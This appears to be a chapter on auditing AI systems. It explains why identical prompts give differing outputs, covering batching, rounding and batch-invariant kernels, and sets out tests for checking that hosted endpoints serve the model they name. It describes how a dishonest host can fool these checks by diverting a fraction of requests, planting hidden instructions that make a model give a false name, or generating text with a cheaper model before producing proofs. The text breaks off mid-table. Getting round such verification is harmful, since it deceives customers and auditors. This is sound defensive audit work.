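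Many systems produce something longer than a label, and their runs may diverge at an early step that nobody checks. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (February 2026), Cui and Alexander asked six models to write programs that analyse 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick from 2013 to 2024. Each program had to combine the yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, fit a straight line relating that rate to the number of appointments, and draw a chart.

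Cui and Alexander gave the instructions either all at once or in five successive prompts, at four temperatures from 0 to 1. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. All GPT-5-mini runs used a temperature of 1, the only one it accepts. Runs with identical settings could give different results, even at temperature zero. The slope of the fitted line varied in size and sign, so busier organisations appeared to reappoint more people in some runs and fewer in others. In most runs the relationship was not statistically significant, which matched a human analyst's finding, but a few runs would have led a reader to report a relationship.

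The results fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace mainly to how the data were prepared. The second step marks a record as a reappointment if the same name, position and organisation have appeared before. The way the program sorts ties determines which record counts as the first, and the instructions left some choices of this kind open. Human analysts differ in the same way. Cui and Alexander cite an experiment in which 29 teams used one dataset to study whether football referees show more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

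They recommend running such an analysis several times and looking at the spread of results. This is good advice. A drawback of replicability is that a model that always resolved the ties in the same way would pass a same-answer test, but its user might never learn that another reasonable choice gives a different slope.

The study also shows why a tester needs a rule for failed runs. Cui and Alexander measure consistency as the share of runs that match the most common output, but they count only runs that produced an output. By that measure, a program that crashes in nine of ten runs scores 100 per cent. Failures were common enough to matter. Gemini Flash 3 failed every run when it received the instructions in five prompts, because it mishandled a file path, but finished every run when it received them all at once. Suzuki counts an unreadable answer as different from every other run, which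 is the safer rule for an audit.

### How Suzuki made a whole pipeline repeat itself

The GFLOPS software does the same job as the commercial models, but in stages. It extracts the text from each document, using character recognition for scanned pages, and splits it into pieces of at most 1,400 characters. It converts each piece into an embedding and finds the six pieces that best match the requirement. Gemma 4 31B, a model that anyone can download, then writes the assessment on the company's own server. Finally, a fixed rule checks that every quotation appears in the source.

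Suzuki had to make each stage deterministic separately. The language model always takes the most probable token. The search compares the requirement with every piece of the device's documents, because the faster approximate methods can return different pieces after they are rebuilt. One such method, rebuilt with the documents in reverse order, gave the same six results for only 5 of 33 questions. The server also runs with batch invariance, so a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests are running at the same time.

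Suzuki tested the effect of batch invariance on one machine by sending the 70 prompts to Gemma from eight senders at once, five times each. With batch invariance off, the text changed on 58 prompts and the label on 5. Turning it on eliminated these changes but lengthened the run by 18 per cent. Because the model, prompts and hardware stayed the same, this is much better evidence of a causal effect than any comparison between commercial services. The result also fits the abstract of *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, which reports that models behind commercial interfaces reproduced their own output 22.1 per cent of the time at temperature zero, against 95.6 per cent for models run locally.

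The full pipeline produced 776 assessments from 337 documents. Suzuki repeated the process from an empty database, in a different order, after interruptions, on another machine and on a later day. The software stores a hash of each stage's output, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and every hash matched. On a different model of graphics chip, however, 34 of the 776 labels changed. A second machine with that chip reproduced the first one's results exactly, so the difference came from the type of chip, and the record of a test has to name it. The law requires manufacturers to keep these technical files for at least ten years, and by then the chip may no longer be on sale.

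### Repetition is not rewording

A same-answer test repeats one wording, but people phrase the same question in different ways. A frozen model that runs without sampling on controlled hardware passes any such test, but it may still give different answers to "Is this meter accurate enough?" and "Does this meter meet the accuracy requirement?"

*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* measured both properties on the same models, using the gap between each model's ratings of humans and of AI. When the researchers split the repeated runs into two halves, the gaps in the two halves correlated at 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation between different wordings of the question averaged only 0.53. Someone who had only repeated the prompt would have thought the measurement very reliable.

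In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how rewording questions about facts and mathematics affected the answers of 13 models. They had a model rewrite each question in several ways, discarded versions too close to the original wording, and used two automatic checks to remove any that had changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. Rewording hardly changed accuracy. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 per cent with the original wording and 38.4 per cent when the researchers took its most common result across all the wordings. But its results conflicted on 30 per cent of those questions, meaning that one wording might produce a correct answer and another a wrong answer or none. Across all the models and question sets, the share of questions with conflicting results reached 47 per cent.

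Some of this conflict may arise because models can give different answers even when the wording stays the same. Faghih and colleagues switched off sampling so that only the wording would vary, but commercial services can still vary at that setting, and four of the 13 models were OpenAI's. A test of rewording therefore needs repeated runs of the original question for comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) included such runs when it measured the similarity of 42 models' answers to open-ended prompts. The average similarity was 0.821 for answers to the same wording and 0.781 for answers to different wordings. Rewording therefore lowered similarity by 0.040, a much smaller effect than the second figure alone might suggest.

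*Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu, 2025) defines consistency as giving matching responses to "the same or semantically identical prompts", so the term covers both repeated and rephrased questions. If a vendor describes a model as consistent, the auditor should ask whether the vendor repeated the question or rephrased it.

### Correct answers and later updates

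A pass does not show that the answers are right, and Suzuki did not measure whether they were, but disagreement between runs is a useful warning. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked three models from late 2024 about the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, ten times per question, and had lawyers check the most common answer. The more often that answer had come up, the less likely it was to misstate the law. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, however, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models applied a concept the same way when writing an answer and when later judging it, and found that the more consistent models reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed medical errors. This is a different kind of consistency from repeating an answer, and ten models is a small sample, but the finding is a reason not to choose a model on consistency alone.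 An auditor can use disagreement to decide which answers to check first, without treating the rest as correct.

A pass also applies only to the version tested, and an update interrupted Suzuki's study. Suzuki had tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, but on 13 October the Gemini API began answering requests for that model with Gemini 3.6 Flash, while Google's other route still served the old version. Google had announced the switch five days earlier and the responses named the new version, so Suzuki noticed and reran the tests on it.

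## A thousand identical requests to one model, and the arithmetic behind the differences

Suzuki stopped Gemma's answers from changing by switching on batch invariance. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment that shows why this works. The company's engineers sent one language model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. They then replaced some of the routines that do the model's arithmetic, sent the request another 1,000 times, and received the same text every time.

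### Where the answers parted

The model was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large one from Alibaba that anyone can download. The engineers asked it "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The first 102 tokens were identical in all the answers. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city.

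This first split accounts for little of the variety. The eight answers that don't mention Queens can supply at most 8 of the 80 texts, so at least 72 texts mention Queens and diverge later. The most common text appeared only 78 times, in 7.8 per cent of runs. Two answers picked at random had a 1.6 per cent chance of differing at token 103, but at least a 92 per cent chance of differing somewhere.

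### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, a format like scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the remaining 3.4. Digits lost in this way don't come back, so a sum can depend on which numbers the computer adds first. Thinking Machines gives an extreme case, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

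(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 is lost in rounding. In the second, it adds the 0.1 after the two large numbers have cancelled.

Language models commonly use a number format called BF16, which rounds much more coarsely than the older FP32 because it has 7 binary digits for the fraction instead of 23. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 as well. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders.

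A language model computes enormous numbers of such sums, many with thousands of terms. Even a short sum can vary with the order of addition. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

### How other people's requests can change a word

A server usually groups requests into batches because a graphics chip (GPU) has many cores that work in parallel, and a single request would leave most of them idle. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.

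The batch size in turn affects the order of addition. When the batch is large, a kernel, the routine that carries out one operation on the chip, may give each core whole sums to calculate. With a small batch there are too few sums to occupy every core, so the kernel splits each one into pieces, gives these to several cores and then adds the subtotals. The numbers are the same in both cases, but the rounding happens in different places. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) includes real code that calculates the number of pieces directly from the number of requests in the batch.

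Thinking Machines shows the effect with one matrix multiplication. The engineers computed the first row of the result by itself, then again as one of 2,048 rows. Some entries differed, by as much as 1,669. Each entry was the sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each, so the difference was small relative to the largest products, but in exact arithmetic it would be zero. Rerunning the script on the same chip and software gives the same discrepancy.

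Most of these differences never reach the reader. At temperature zero, a small change in the scores does nothing if one token is well ahead. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues found a place where two runs of the same question, in BF16, had produced identical text so far and then chose different words:

| Next token | Probability in one run | Probability in the other |
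|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have", which was more probable in the second run by a hundredth of a percentage point. Rounding had moved both probabilities by about three points, so it could have reversed even a lead of almost six points.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured such shifts in four models as they varied the other requests in the batch. The shifts were considerable for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for tokens that were almost certain or almost impossible. They were of similar size in all four models and on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. If some models' answers vary more than others', it is probably because more of their tokens have intermediate probabilities or because their answers are longer.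 Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could estimate how prone a model is to this variation from the token probabilities of a single run. This would take far less computation than running a prompt 59 times, but the tester would need access to the probabilities.

Once two answers differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again with other requests arriving alongside them. The first few hundred tokens typically matched. After the first mismatch, most pairs of answers had almost no further run of matching tokens.

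### How small risks add up

If two runs have a chance p of choosing different tokens at each step, the chance that they diverge somewhere within n tokens is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For illustration, if p, the chance of divergence at each token, is 0.1 per cent, then the chance that an answer diverges is about 10 per cent for 100 tokens, 63 per cent for 1,000 tokens and above 99.99 per cent for 10,000.

In practice, the risk of a split varies from token to token and is concentrated at near-ties, which is why all 1,000 Feynman answers matched for the first 102 tokens. The formula still explains why a one-word label can look stable while a long report from the same model almost never repeats. It also suggests that reasoning models should repeat themselves least, because they write out long working before they answer.

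### Why "random GPU threads" is an incomplete account

A common explanation is that the differences arise by chance inside the chip, where thousands of threads, or parallel strands of work, finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results in the order they arrive. Yuan and colleagues give a version of it when they write that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum.

An operation called an atomic add does let the order of addition change from run to run, because each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. But Thinking Machines points out that language models normally generate text without atomic adds, since programmers have found other ways to combine results with almost no loss of speed. Bao and colleagues also describe atomic adds as uncommon in text generation. The Thinking Machines engineers had a GPU multiply the same two matrices 1,000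 times, and every result was identical to the last bit, even though the GPU was using floating point and many threads.

If threads were the cause of the differences, an auditor might get a different answer even on a machine with no other users, and no record of past requests would be enough to reproduce it. If batching is the cause, the server is deterministic as long as "the input" means the whole batch, so its operator could in principle reproduce an answer exactly by replaying the batch. A customer can't do this, because they neither see nor control the other requests in it. Switching to ordinary processors or Google's TPUs wouldn't help, since they also serve requests in batches.

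Conde, Qi and colleagues tested the batching account more directly in *Reproducible by Seed?* (November 2026), an image study of six text-to-image models. Keeping the prompt and seed fixed, they generated each image alone and again in a batch, usually of eight, then replayed both runs exactly. Every replay they report matched its original pixel for pixel, but batching changed nearly every image. With SDXL in BF16, all 100 prompts gave the same image when repeated alone, while none of the 2,504 images made in batches matched the solo version. If randomness in the threads had caused these differences, the replays would have differed too.

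In one model, Janus-Pro-7B, the researchers also changed which prompts shared the batch and where the target prompt stood in it. The target image stayed the same as long as the batch held eight prompts, so it depended on the number of other prompts and not on their content. This may not hold for every system. A model using the 8-bit format FP8 may calculate one scaling factor for the whole batch, and then one user's request can affect the arithmetic of another's.

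The visibility of the change depended heavily on the model. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, FLUX 3 Klein scored 0.999 in BF16, a difference nobody would notice, and Janus-Pro-7B scored about 0.4. HiDream-O1 did not change at all in two of the three formats tested. Janus-Pro-7B and Emu3.5, the two most sensitive models, build an image token by token, as a language model builds a text, so one flipped token can affect all the later ones. The other four refine the whole picture at every step. Conde and colleagues suspect this difference explains the gap but haven't confirmed it. Most of the altered images were as good as the originals. One exception was a scoreboard that Qwen-Image drew with the right digits when it processed the request alone and the wrong ones when it processed the request in a batch.

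### How far a test score can move

New York City and Queens are both acceptable answers, so the Feynman experiment doesn't show whether rounding can make a right answer wrong. Yuan and colleagues tested this with four small language models and five sets of mathematics and programming problems. (Their paper also appeared under the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.) They ran every model without sampling in twelve settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Only these settings changed, so with exact arithmetic each model would have had the same score on a given problem set all twelve times.

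The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy (roughly the typical distance from the average), in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with 10 binary digits for the fraction.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
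| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

(Some of the zeros appear in the paper as numbers like 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, presumably a rounding error in the calculation of the standard deviation.)

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, and Yuan and colleagues let them write up to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the other two. Their results varied more, as we would expect if small risks build up over a longer answer. The length of their answers also varied. For the first model in the table, the number of tokens spent on a given AIME'24 problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 across the twelve settings in BF16, enough to noticeably change the cost for anyone who pays by the token.

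The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems, since the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although almost every answer diverged at some point. Gains and losses mostly cancel out in a large test, but a customer or patient who relies on a single answer does not benefit from that averaging. Yuan and colleagues did not test any large models, so the size of the effect in today's leading systems is uncertain.

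An auditor who gets 50 per cent on a 30-problem test when the vendor advertised 57 has little reason to suspect a different model, because the two may have used different chips. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the average of many sampled runs, with error bars, or using FP32 for a single run without sampling. When the first DeepSeek model answered AIME'24 with sampling in BF16, averaging more runs reduced the standard deviation across settings from 1.7 points with 16 runs to 0.4 with 64. With 64 runs, FP32 varied more than BF16, which suggests that much of the remaining variation came from random sampling rather than rounding.

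### Batch-invariant kernels

The Thinking Machines engineers made their 1,000 answers identical by fixing the order of addition. Three operations in a typical language model add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, which keeps values in a manageable range; matrix multiplication; and attention, which weights the earlier tokens. For the first two, dividing the work the same way at every batch size is enough, even when this leaves some cores idle.

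Attention is harder because its sums grow with the length of the text, and a single core would take too long to compute them. The usual kernel splits the work into a number of pieces that depends on the load, so 1,000 earlier tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 at one moment and differently later. The Thinking Machines version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

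Batch-invariant kernels are slower. The company timed them on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one that wrote the 80 texts about Feynman. Willison (2025) mentions, in a blog post also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that the company's demonstration code also runs Qwen3-8B, so it is easy to attribute the 80 texts to the wrong model. Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Even the 42-second run took 62 per cent longer than the original. Suzuki's smaller slowdown with Gemma, a year later, came from a different model, machine and workload.

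In January 2026, Gond and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, measured a larger loss of speed in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models on a server. With eleven requests in progress, SGLang normally produced 931 tokens a second. If just one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to go through SGLang's slower, batch-invariant kernels, and the rate fell to about 415, a loss the researchers put at 56 per cent. This is close to a worst case, because batch-invariant kernels waste the most capacity when the batch is small. In tests with thousands of requests waiting, the loss was between 24 and 36 per cent. Gond and colleagues were also promoting their own alternative, and the kernels may have improved since.

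New kernels can bring the problem back. Programmers now use AI agents to write kernels, and the usual tests check speed and whether the results are close enough to a reference. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published AI-written kernels for which batch invariance is a meaningful requirement and found that 19 violated it. When they added batch-invariance checks to three kernel-writing agents, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent, and the kernels kept most of their speed advantage. An operator who installs a faster kernel should therefore repeat the same-answer test, even if the kernel has passed the usual correctness tests.

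### Higher precision and LayerCast

A second remedy makes the rounding errors smaller without controlling the order of addition. FP32 has 16 more fraction bits than BF16, so each error is tens of thousands of times smaller and seldom large enough to reverse a near-tie. On the hardest programming problems, answers from the first DeepSeek model in the table diverged after 44 tokens on average in BF16. In FP32, the answers that diverged at all did so after about 5,800 tokens.

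But 24 per cent of those answers still diverged. Higher precision makes a flip unlikely but not impossible, and a long enough answer will eventually reach a tie close enough to flip. FP32 also takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues.

Their own method, LayerCast, uses 34 per cent less memory than ordinary FP32. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the model multiplies by it, so the full-size weights are never all in memory at once. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged across batch sizes and numbers of GPUs. It saves memory more than time because all the arithmetic is still in FP32.

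Batch-invariant kernels give identical results only on the same hardware and software, as Suzuki's test on a second type of chip showed. FP32 makes differences between chips rarer too, although it can't guarantee identical results, so it suits two laboratories that want to compare scores. Batch invariance is the better choice for a company that wants to regenerate a letter on the machine that produced it.

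### Decode, verify and roll back

LLM-42, the alternative from Gond and colleagues, lets the server generate text quickly with its ordinary kernels, then checks the result.

Suppose the server has settled the first token of an answer. It drafts the next three as usual, in whatever batch is running, then passes all four tokens through the same model again in a block whose size never changes. Most kernels add in the same order when their input size is the same, so this second pass is repeatable. It produces the model's token for each of the three drafted positions and for one more. If all three drafted tokens match, the server releases them along with the extra token. If the second drafted token doesn't match, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the token from the check, discards the third and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results it stored while drafting,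 because their rounding errors could affect later tokens.

The check is fast because the model can process existing tokens all at once but must generate new ones one at a time. Mismatches are also rare enough that more than half of the requests in one test needed no correction. When one of eleven requests had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, compared with 931 without a repeatability guarantee and 415 in SGLang's batch-invariant mode.

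Short blocks require more checking, but long ones waste more work because the server has to discard everything in the block that follows a mismatch. In the same test, the server redid 7 per cent of tokens with blocks of 32 and 46 per cent with blocks of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short blocks from several requests together.

The prototype has other drawbacks. Each check briefly halts every request on the server, including those that don't need checking. The system also can't reuse stored work from earlier turns of a conversation, which many services do to save money. When every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was 6 per cent slower than SGLang's batch-invariant mode on one workload of ordinary chat requests, though it was faster on the other seven. Gond and colleagues measured its speed only on an 8-billion-parameter model.

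### Who can use these remedies

Conde and colleagues, who checked the documentation in November 2026, report that SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, both have batch-invariant modes. They also list two newer schemes, CoRun and BlockLock, which keep the batch size constant and leave the kernels mostly unchanged. A company that runs a downloaded model can therefore get repeatable text if it accepts the slowdown. Image models have no complete fix yet. The researchers corrected individual operations in three of them, but this didn't make any whole pipeline batch-invariant in general. Generating one image at a time removes the effect of batching but is considerably slower, and a different GPU may still produce a different picture.

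A customer of a commercial service has less choice, since the provider decides how to batch requests and which kernels to use. Given Suzuki's results with commercial deployments, a regulator that demands identical text in effect requires either a self-hosted model or a provider willing to offer a repeatable mode, presumably at a higher price.

Developers have their own reason to want repeatable arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives scores for them and learns from the result. Often one program runs the model to write the answers and another trains it. If their arithmetic differs slightly, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answers, so the model being trained is not quite the one that wrote them. In a Thinking Machines experiment, the scores collapsed partway through training when the engineers ignored this mismatch. Training ran smoothly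 when the two programs agreed bit for bit, but a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

### Does one fixed answer hide too much?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) say identical answers are the wrong goal. They argue that a language model defines a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and that showing only one conceals how uncertain the model is. Some reasoning methods also need varied answers, for example those that solve a problem several times and take the most common result. Most seriously for an audit, dangerous answers may be rare, and the researchers report that tests based on a single fixed answer systematically underestimate such risks.

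Testing a model with sampling switched off can miss rare failures that occur when customers use it with sampling on. Suppose that, with sampling on, a model gives dangerous medical advice once in 200 replies to a certain question. If the most probable answer is harmless, a tester who switches sampling off will see that answer every time, even after 1,000 runs. With sampling on, 1,000 runs would contain about five dangerous replies on average, and the chance of seeing none is below 1 per cent.

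This argument counts against testing only with sampling turned off. It is much weaker against repeatable arithmetic, because a batch-invariant server can still sample. Gond and colleagues describe a seeded sampler in SGLang that stays repeatable when requests are batched. A tester could run the medical question with 1,000 different seeds, find the five bad replies and regenerate each one to study what went wrong. Joshi and colleagues consider it a drawback that determinism makes a harmful prompt work reliably once somebody has found it. That reliability would help an attacker, but it would also help an engineer confirm that a repair worked.

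Rounding is also a poor way to discover what else a model might say. It can change a word only when the two leading candidates have nearly equal probabilities. "Queens" and "New" were presumably almost equally likely at token 103 of the Feynman answers, so sampling at a temperature of 1 would have produced each of them often. With rounding, "Queens" appeared 992 times and "New" 8 times. Those proportions reflect the batches that happened to be running on the server, and they are a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

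The two sides partly agree. Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-for-bit repetition is very valuable for debugging, checking that an update has broken nothing, and some scientific audits, but they want the default to be a stable distribution of answers with stable meaning. Gond and colleagues think most requests don't need to be repeatable and some benefit from variety, so LLM-42 lets the user ask for determinism one request at a time. An auditor could use both modes on the same system, sampling many answers to estimate how often it fails and then rerunning the failures under fixed conditions to find out why.

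## Checking whether a provider still serves the model it names

Many companies sell access to the same downloadable models. In the summer of 2024, for example, at least nine hosted Llama, a family of language models whose weights Meta publishes. Each host had reasons to alter the model. Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, saves money but slightly changes token probabilities. A host may also add a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made), fine-tune the model (train it a little further), or run a smaller model under the larger one's name. The customer sees only text, so an auditor who has approved a model needs a way to check that a host's endpoint, the address that receives customers' requests, still runs that model.

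An auditor can download a model's weights, switch off sampling and compare its replies with the provider's, but a mismatch proves very little. Honest providers use different chips, software and batch sizes, so rounding alone can make their answers diverge. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this check on 100 prompts with two small models, and the providers' outputs never exactly matched the local copy's.

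Cruder checks, by contrast, miss real changes. Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable because some models will give a false name if the host adds a hidden instruction to do so, and even without one, a model can seldom report correctly whether it has been quantised. Benchmark scores may also barely differ. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Cai and colleagues measured 78.2 per cent for the original Llama-3-70B and 77.8 per cent for an 8-bit version. Programs they trained to distinguish the two versions' text did no better than guessing. A more promising approach is to collect many answers from each source and test whether both sets come from the same distribution.

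### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the reference weights and to the endpoint, with sampling on and the same settings, and then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity of two reference answers + average similarity of two endpoint answers − 2 × average similarity of a reference answer and an endpoint answer

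If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the MMD close to zero. The rule for measuring similarity is called a kernel. Gao and colleagues mainly use a string kernel that counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token.

Suppose the only prompt is "The cat sat on the", and the auditor collects four answers from each source:

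- Reference: mat, mat, mat, hat
- Endpoint: hat, hat, hat, mat

Two identical words match in three positions, while "mat" and "hat" match in two. The reference answers form six pairs, three identical and three mixed, so their average similarity is (3 × 3 + 3 × 2) / 6 = 2.5. The endpoint's average is also 2.5. Of the 16 pairs with one word from each source, 6 are identical and 10 are mixed, which gives an average of 2.375.

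MMD = 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 2.375 = 0.25

To find out whether 0.25 is large, the auditor pools the eight words and calculates the MMD for each of the 70 ways to split them into two groups of four. In 34 of these splits the MMD is 0.25 or more, so the p-value is 34/70, or 0.49. A difference this large would be unremarkable if the provider were serving the model it names. If the reference had answered "mat" four times and the endpoint "hat" four times, the MMD would be 2. Only 2 of the 70 splits would give an MMD that large, so the p-value would be 0.03.

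The test is more sensitive with more answers. With 40 answers from each source in the original three-to-one proportions, fewer than one deal in 10,000 would produce a difference that large. A sample of that size has too many possible deals to list, so a program tries perhaps 1,000 at random, which is called the permutation method. In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues instead compared the reference with itself 1,000 times to see how much the MMD varies by chance. They report that permutation shows the same trends.

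Giving credit for partial matches is important because long answers hardly ever repeat exactly. A kernel that counts only identical answers might yield no matches in a small sample.

### How small a change the test can detect

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5 per cent significance level. The test's median power, its chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4 per cent across the alterations, but it varied a great deal between models:

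| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

At this sample size, the test would detect a switch to an 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B only slightly more often than it raises a false alarm, so a pass is almost no evidence against that switch. When the model was replaced with one from another family, the test detected the change every time.

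The smallest change that a test of this kind can detect shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many answers.

A dishonest host can exploit this by altering only some of its answers. When Cai and colleagues took a fifth of the answers from an 8-bit model and the rest from the original, the test's power fell to about 5 per cent, no better than chance. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models from ten families and addresses this case by also estimating what share of requests a reseller has diverted to another model.

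The string kernel also misses some differences however many answers are sampled, because it compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores which tokens appear together. Suppose a model decides two loan applications at once. The reference answers "yes yes" or "no no", half the time each, while the endpoint answers "yes no" or "no yes", also half the time each. Each position contains "yes" half the time in both cases, so the MMD is zero, although the two sources never give the same answer. Other kernels can detect this difference, but they usually need larger samples.

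### Audits of Llama hosts and resellers

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that served four Llama models, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. They rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision version and the common 16-bit version. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent per endpoint, they would expect less than one rejection by chance. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks' four and one of Replicate's two. Those services have since changed, so the figures are not a guide to today's hosts.

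In one example, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B had to continue a reference to a book about horror films. Its sampled continuations kept giving the same publisher and year, while those from Meta's weights varied. On the Wikipedia prompts, its outputs differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different model, did.

The choice of prompts affected the results. Eight of the 11 endpoints failed on extracts from Wikipedia. The other three failed only on programming tasks or chat questions, so a test using Wikipedia alone would have cleared them. An auditor should therefore draw test prompts from the customer's own work and treat a pass as evidence about that kind of prompt only. Even then, the test could miss a change that appears only on rare inputs, such as a backdoor activated by a secret phrase.

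Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two hosts to disclose changes that could affect outputs, in its case quantisation. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no host saw the results before publication.

Later audits have also found differences. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to commercial models. The reference answers came from the official service, so the auditors did not need the weights. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions on two sets of hard questions. In August 2026, *Ventor-QTest* (2026) used a different statistic to compare an official service with six other routes. All six differed from the official service, while a comparison of the official service with itself found no difference. But the audit used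 only 12 test contexts and could not establish whether the cause was the weights, the number format or the way the host ran the model.

A failed test does not prove fraud, since even the text a host wraps around each prompt can change the answers. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by checking that their local prompts had the same number of tokens as the hosts'.

### Recomputing the host's own text

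An auditor with the weights can learn more from each answer by feeding the prompt and the host's answer into a trusted copy of the model. The copy scores every position in one quick pass, as LLM-42 does when it checks a draft. Each position is scored using the host's own preceding text, so one harmless flip early in an answer doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host records evidence as it generates text. For every 32 tokens, it packs the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer into a 258-byte proof. The method uses the largest numbers because rounding disturbs them least. The auditor recomputes these numbers and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. The proof fails if more than 38 of the 128 differ, or if the remaining digits are too far apart.

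This threshold produced no false alarms or misses in the main tests. Honest runs on different chips and software never had more than 28 mismatches, while a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 and a different model at least 125. However, the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was small, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

A host could also cheat by writing the answer with a cheaper model and then running the real model over it to produce a valid proof. The proof would show only that the real model had processed the text, not that the model had written it. The host would save less than it might seem, since it would still have to pay for a pass through the real model.

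Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, deal with this by checking the random draws as well. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can regenerate those random numbers and find the token that the trusted copy would have chosen. The host's token then receives a penalty:

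penalty = (score + T × random number) for the auditor's token − (score + T × random number) for the host's token

Take the customer-support assistant from the first section, at T = 1, with random numbers made up for illustration:

| Next action | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
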